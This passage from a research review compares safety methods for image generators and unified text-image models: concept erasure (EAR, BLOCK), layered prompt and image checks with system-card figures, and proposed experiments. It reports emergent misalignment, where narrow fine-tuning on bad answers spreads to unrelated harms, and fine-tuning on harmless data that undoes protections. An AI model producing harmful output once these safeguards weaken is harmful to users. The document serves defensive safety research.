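|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Weights of 55 probes | Embeddings of 210 unsafe terms |
| Harmless comparison | Alpaca prompts | None |
| Average subtracted first | No | Yes |
| Definition of effective rank | Components needed for 95% of the energy | Exponential of the entropy |
| Highest possible value | 55 | 209 |
| Reported value | 1 at nearly every layer | 187.47 |

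A probe's weights describe how to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, while an embedding describes a term's whole meaning. All 55 probes could use the same boundary even if the harmful prompts had nothing else in common. The first study also couldn't have produced a rank of 187 for any model, because 55 vectors span at most 55 dimensions.

Subtracting the average direction makes an even greater difference. The section on probes described 55 hypothetical harms, each with its own perpendicular part, compared with a distant harmless average. At a distance of 4.4, their directions have an effective rank of 1 by the 95% rule and about 1.5 by the entropy formula. Subtracting the average from these same directions removes the part that all 55 share and leaves 54 equal components, which raises the effective rank to 52 by the 95% rule and 54 by the entropy formula.

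The energy threshold also affects the measured rank. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes, every layer had a rank of 1 at the 84% threshold, but none did at 95%.

A fair comparison would apply both procedures to both models. In the text encoder, researchers could train one probe per category against the same harmless terms and calculate the rank of the probe weights. In the language model, they could record activations for the same 210 terms, subtract the average and use the entropy formula. Each procedure should give similar results in the two models if the methods account for most of the gap, but the gap should remain if the models themselves differ.

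### Narrow fine-tuning of image generators

Another way to compare the explanations is to look at emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area also starts giving bad answers on unrelated subjects. There appear to be no published experiments that test for an equivalent in image generators.

The closest results involve harmless training data. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety methods, shows that generators protected by ESD, RECE and other methods can produce harmful or explicit images again after fine-tuning on harmless data. Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely safe data raised the rate of unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points in a generator whose original training data had been filtered. Both results show that further training can weaken safety, but neither shows that training on one kind of harm leads to another.

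An experiment on emergent misalignment would therefore need a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, to show whether narrow training on violent images increases other kinds of harmful images more than ordinary fine-tuning does. If this spread depends on earlier alignment training, an image generator without that training should show little of it. If it depends on shared visual patterns, training on violent images should increase self-harm and shocking images more than images of fraud.

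## Options for aligning unified models

To keep a unified model from producing harmful output, a developer can train it to make one decision about each request before it writes or draws anything, put separate controls for each harm in the part of the system that produces images, or do both.

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a boxer in the dressing room after losing a fight. Most pictures would show a tired man with a bruised face, but the model might occasionally draw a graphic head wound that the user didn't ask for, in which case the harm exists only in the finished picture.

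A single decision before generation would miss the wound, because accepting the request was correct. This design is better suited to openly harmful requests, such as one to glorify a beheading, which it could stop whether the user wanted a story or a picture. But if the model fails to recognize a harmful request, no other safeguard covers either kind of output. Models like Janus-Pro would also need a way to decline before they start generating an image.

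Separate image controls could catch the wound, but only if they inspect the picture. A control that picks harm categories from the prompt, as CALM does, might find no violence in the boxer request and leave the picture unchanged. An auditor like GuardPaint's, which examines the partly finished picture, could mark the wound. Separate image controls also miss any harm the developer didn't plan for, and they don't affect the model's text.

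Using both a refusal step and an image check catches more failures, but it also blocks more acceptable requests. If the refusal step rejects 5% of acceptable requests and the image check blocks 5% of the rest, together they block almost 10%.

### Erasing concepts from Janus-Pro

*EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts concept erasure to autoregressive models, which generate a picture one token at a time. Methods built for Stable Diffusion don't carry over directly. Closed-form edits change cross-attention layers, which the autoregressive model Janus-Pro doesn't have. ESD corrects a prediction for the whole picture, while each Janus-Pro token covers one small patch, and most patches have nothing to do with the concept. Applying ESD to randomly chosen patches badly degraded the pictures. Erasing the word "nudity" also had no effect on prompts containing "naked".

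EAR trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept or a substitute. As in ESD, a frozen copy of the model sets the target for the copy under training, but the substitute takes the place of the empty prompt:

target = h(substitute) − η × (h(concept) − h(substitute))

Here h is the activation the model uses to predict an image token, and η was 1. However, the paper's loss formula leaves out the second term, so the trained model may have learned only to imitate the substitute.

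Two measures limit the damage to image quality. The program adds up the error over a window of consecutive tokens before it updates the weights, which keeps single patches from disrupting the picture. It also ignores any window whose error is below a threshold, since that part of the picture probably doesn't show the concept. The best window was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Fan and colleagues retrained five layers of the language model. Retraining only four didn't erase concepts well, and retraining eight or ten damaged unrelated concepts.

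| Erased concept | Images showing it, before | After | FID before (lower is better) | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 57.7% | 24.8% | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Nudity was the hardest concept to erase, and erasing it damaged image quality the most. But the team had used image classifiers to filter the training pairs for churches and Van Gogh, and used unfiltered pairs for nudity. The nudity test prompts also often relied on metaphor and implication, yet EAR still removed over half of the nude images. That makes the result more relevant to the boxer.

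Fan and colleagues didn't test whether erasing nudity affected violent content or changed the model's text output. Janus-Pro also uses the retrained layers for text, so a developer would have to check both effects.

### Replacing the layer between text and image

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOCK, a method that works on both diffusion and autoregressive generators. It replaces only the layer that passes the text encoder's output to the image-producing network. The replacement is a transcoder, a small network that learns to reproduce the original layer's output using a long list of features. Only 32 features can be active for any token, which makes the features easier to link to particular concepts.

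To remove a concept, BLOCK finds the features that are active for the concept's name and changes their output to match that of an empty token. Suppose a feature has a value of 4 for "Van Gogh", and its counterpart for the empty token has a value of 2 and an output vector d, so the counterpart contributes 2d. BLOCK replaces the Van Gogh feature's output vector with 0.5d, so that feature also contributes 4 × 0.5d = 2d.

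On I2P prompts, BLOCK cut NudeNet-style detections of exposed bodies in FLUX.1 Dev from 605 to 153, while FID rose only from 21.3 to 22.8. UCE left 173 detections and raised FID to 30.7.

BLOCK's reported style removal rate in FLUX.1 Dev was 88.6%, which is the share of images in which a judge did not recognize the requested style. That share was already about 68% for the unmodified model, so BLOCK reduced recognizable styles from about 32% of images to 11%. Two competing methods had rates of 66% and 67%, which suggests that they removed almost none of the style.

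Kumar and colleagues also trained a transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five styles and used it to remove five others. It removed 52.6% of the new styles, compared with 71.2% of those it was trained on. The judge missed about 38% of styles even in the unmodified model's images, so the effect on new styles was modest. A transcoder trained without examples of a particular harm might likewise be less effective at removing it.

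The team didn't test a model that also generates text. BLIP3-o has a connection between its frozen language model and its diffusion network, so a developer could try applying BLOCK there without changing the text output. Janus-Pro has no obvious equivalent, because the same language model processes the prompt and generates the picture. BLOCK might also have no effect on the boxer prompt, which may not activate any features for gore.

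### Safeguards in deployed systems

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three layers of protection for an image generator built into a chat model. The chat model can refuse the request, classifiers can block the prompt, and further checks can block the finished picture, including a monitor model trained to reason about content policies. OpenAI tested the system with and without the chat model's refusals. The first three rows below use prompts from human testers who tried to produce violations, and the last row uses prompts that reflect real-world use.

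| Prompts | No violation, checks only | No violation, with refusals | Acceptable requests allowed, checks only | Acceptable requests allowed, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risk areas | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Erotic | 97.1% | 97.9% | 91.2% | 88.4% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | 91.4% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 79.5% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Refusals helped most with violent, abusive or hateful images, but they also blocked the most requests that were acceptable in these categories. Whether such images are harmful often depends on context. For example, OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and hateful symbols in educational settings. The figures measure only what refusals add to the other checks, not how well refusals would work alone.

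In real-world scenarios, refusals blocked another 0.3% of acceptable requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion images a week, and 0.3% of that is 12 million. Newer versions may refuse at a different rate.

The best evidence on harm that appears only in the picture comes from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). In OpenAI's test, 3,112 adversarial prompts produced 685 violating images. The prompt check caught 77.2% of these, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. The prompt check alone would have missed 156 violating images, and the image check caught 129 of those, or 83%. All the prompts were designed to produce violations, so the rate for innocent requests like the boxer could differ.

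The same system has a thinking mode, which reasons before it draws and has learned to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In this mode, 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The checks caught 87.5% of those violations, a lower rate than in the standard mode, perhaps because the remaining cases were harder to detect. The share of images that broke the rules and got past the checks was therefore almost the same in both modes, at about 0.8% in the thinking mode and 0.9% in the standard mode.

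OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results by category for a newer system. The table covers its Sunburst model, again with adversarial prompts.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
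| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

The system let few violating pictures through in any category. It blocked most sexual prompts but drew safe pictures for most hate prompts. The differences in the last column are less reliable because they could come from only a few pictures. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, but the smallest that fit its percentages are 193 sexual prompts, with one violating picture, and 245 wrongdoing prompts, with seven. Neither of these 2026 cards reports how often the checks block acceptable requests.

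Products from other companies also differ in how they respond. *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5 on the T2ISafety benchmark. According to the paper, Nano Banana Pro alters prompts to produce safer pictures, while Seedream tends to either block a request or produce something harmful. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content.

### Experimental support for the options

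These results favour combining a shared decision with checks on the finished picture, but the support for each part varies.

| Recommendation | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check finished pictures as well as prompts | Experiment | In Images 2.0, the image check caught most of the violations that the prompt check missed |
| Let the model decline before drawing | Experiment, with a cost | Refusals reduced violations in GPT-4o but blocked more acceptable requests |
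| Give sexual content its own image control | Experiment in image generators only | Guidance for other harms did little for sexual prompts in Stable Diffusion |
| Repeat safety training after adding image generation | Inference | Unified models were less safe than the language models they came from, but the cause is uncertain |
| Put concept removal between the language model and the image network | Inference | BLOCK worked in ordinary image generators that have such a connection |

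### Tests across harms and outputs

To find out how much one safeguard covers, a developer could train a model to avoid one harm in either text or pictures, then test it on other harms in both. The next table shows the expected results of training a model to avoid only violent text, depending on what the model shares across harms and between text and pictures. "Falls" means the model produces less of that harm.

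| What the model shares | Violent text | Violent pictures | Hateful text | Hateful pictures | Acceptable requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision for everything | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| A mechanism across harms, in text only | Falls | Little change | Falls | Little change | Unchanged |
| A mechanism across outputs, for violence only | Falls | Falls | Little change | Little change | Unchanged |
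| Nothing, but training caused general damage | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The text and picture requests should have matched targets, such as a written description and a drawing of the same attack. Malware would be a poor choice because it has no natural visual equivalent. Developers should also remove prompts that belong to two categories, as Orgad and colleagues did.

Acceptable requests should cover subjects close to each harm, such as the boxer or a surgical operation for violence and a museum display about propaganda for hate. The comparison also needs a control model trained to avoid something harmless, such as boats. It should score refusals, damaged pictures, harm in general and the specific harm under test separately.

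Each set needs nearly 400 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% at the 5% significance level. Three harms, two output types, and both harmful and acceptable requests make 12 sets, or 4,800 outputs per model. Training a separate model on each harm in either text or pictures gives six models. With two boat controls and the original, there are nine models and 43,200 outputs, which is practical with an automatic judge if people check a sample.

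Harm that appears only in the finished picture needs a separate, larger test because it may be rare. If 2% of boxer pictures showed a graphic wound, a set of 400 would contain about eight such pictures. A developer would need about 5,000 pictures to get 100 harmful examples, and could use the other 4,900 to measure how often the image check blocks an ordinary bruise.
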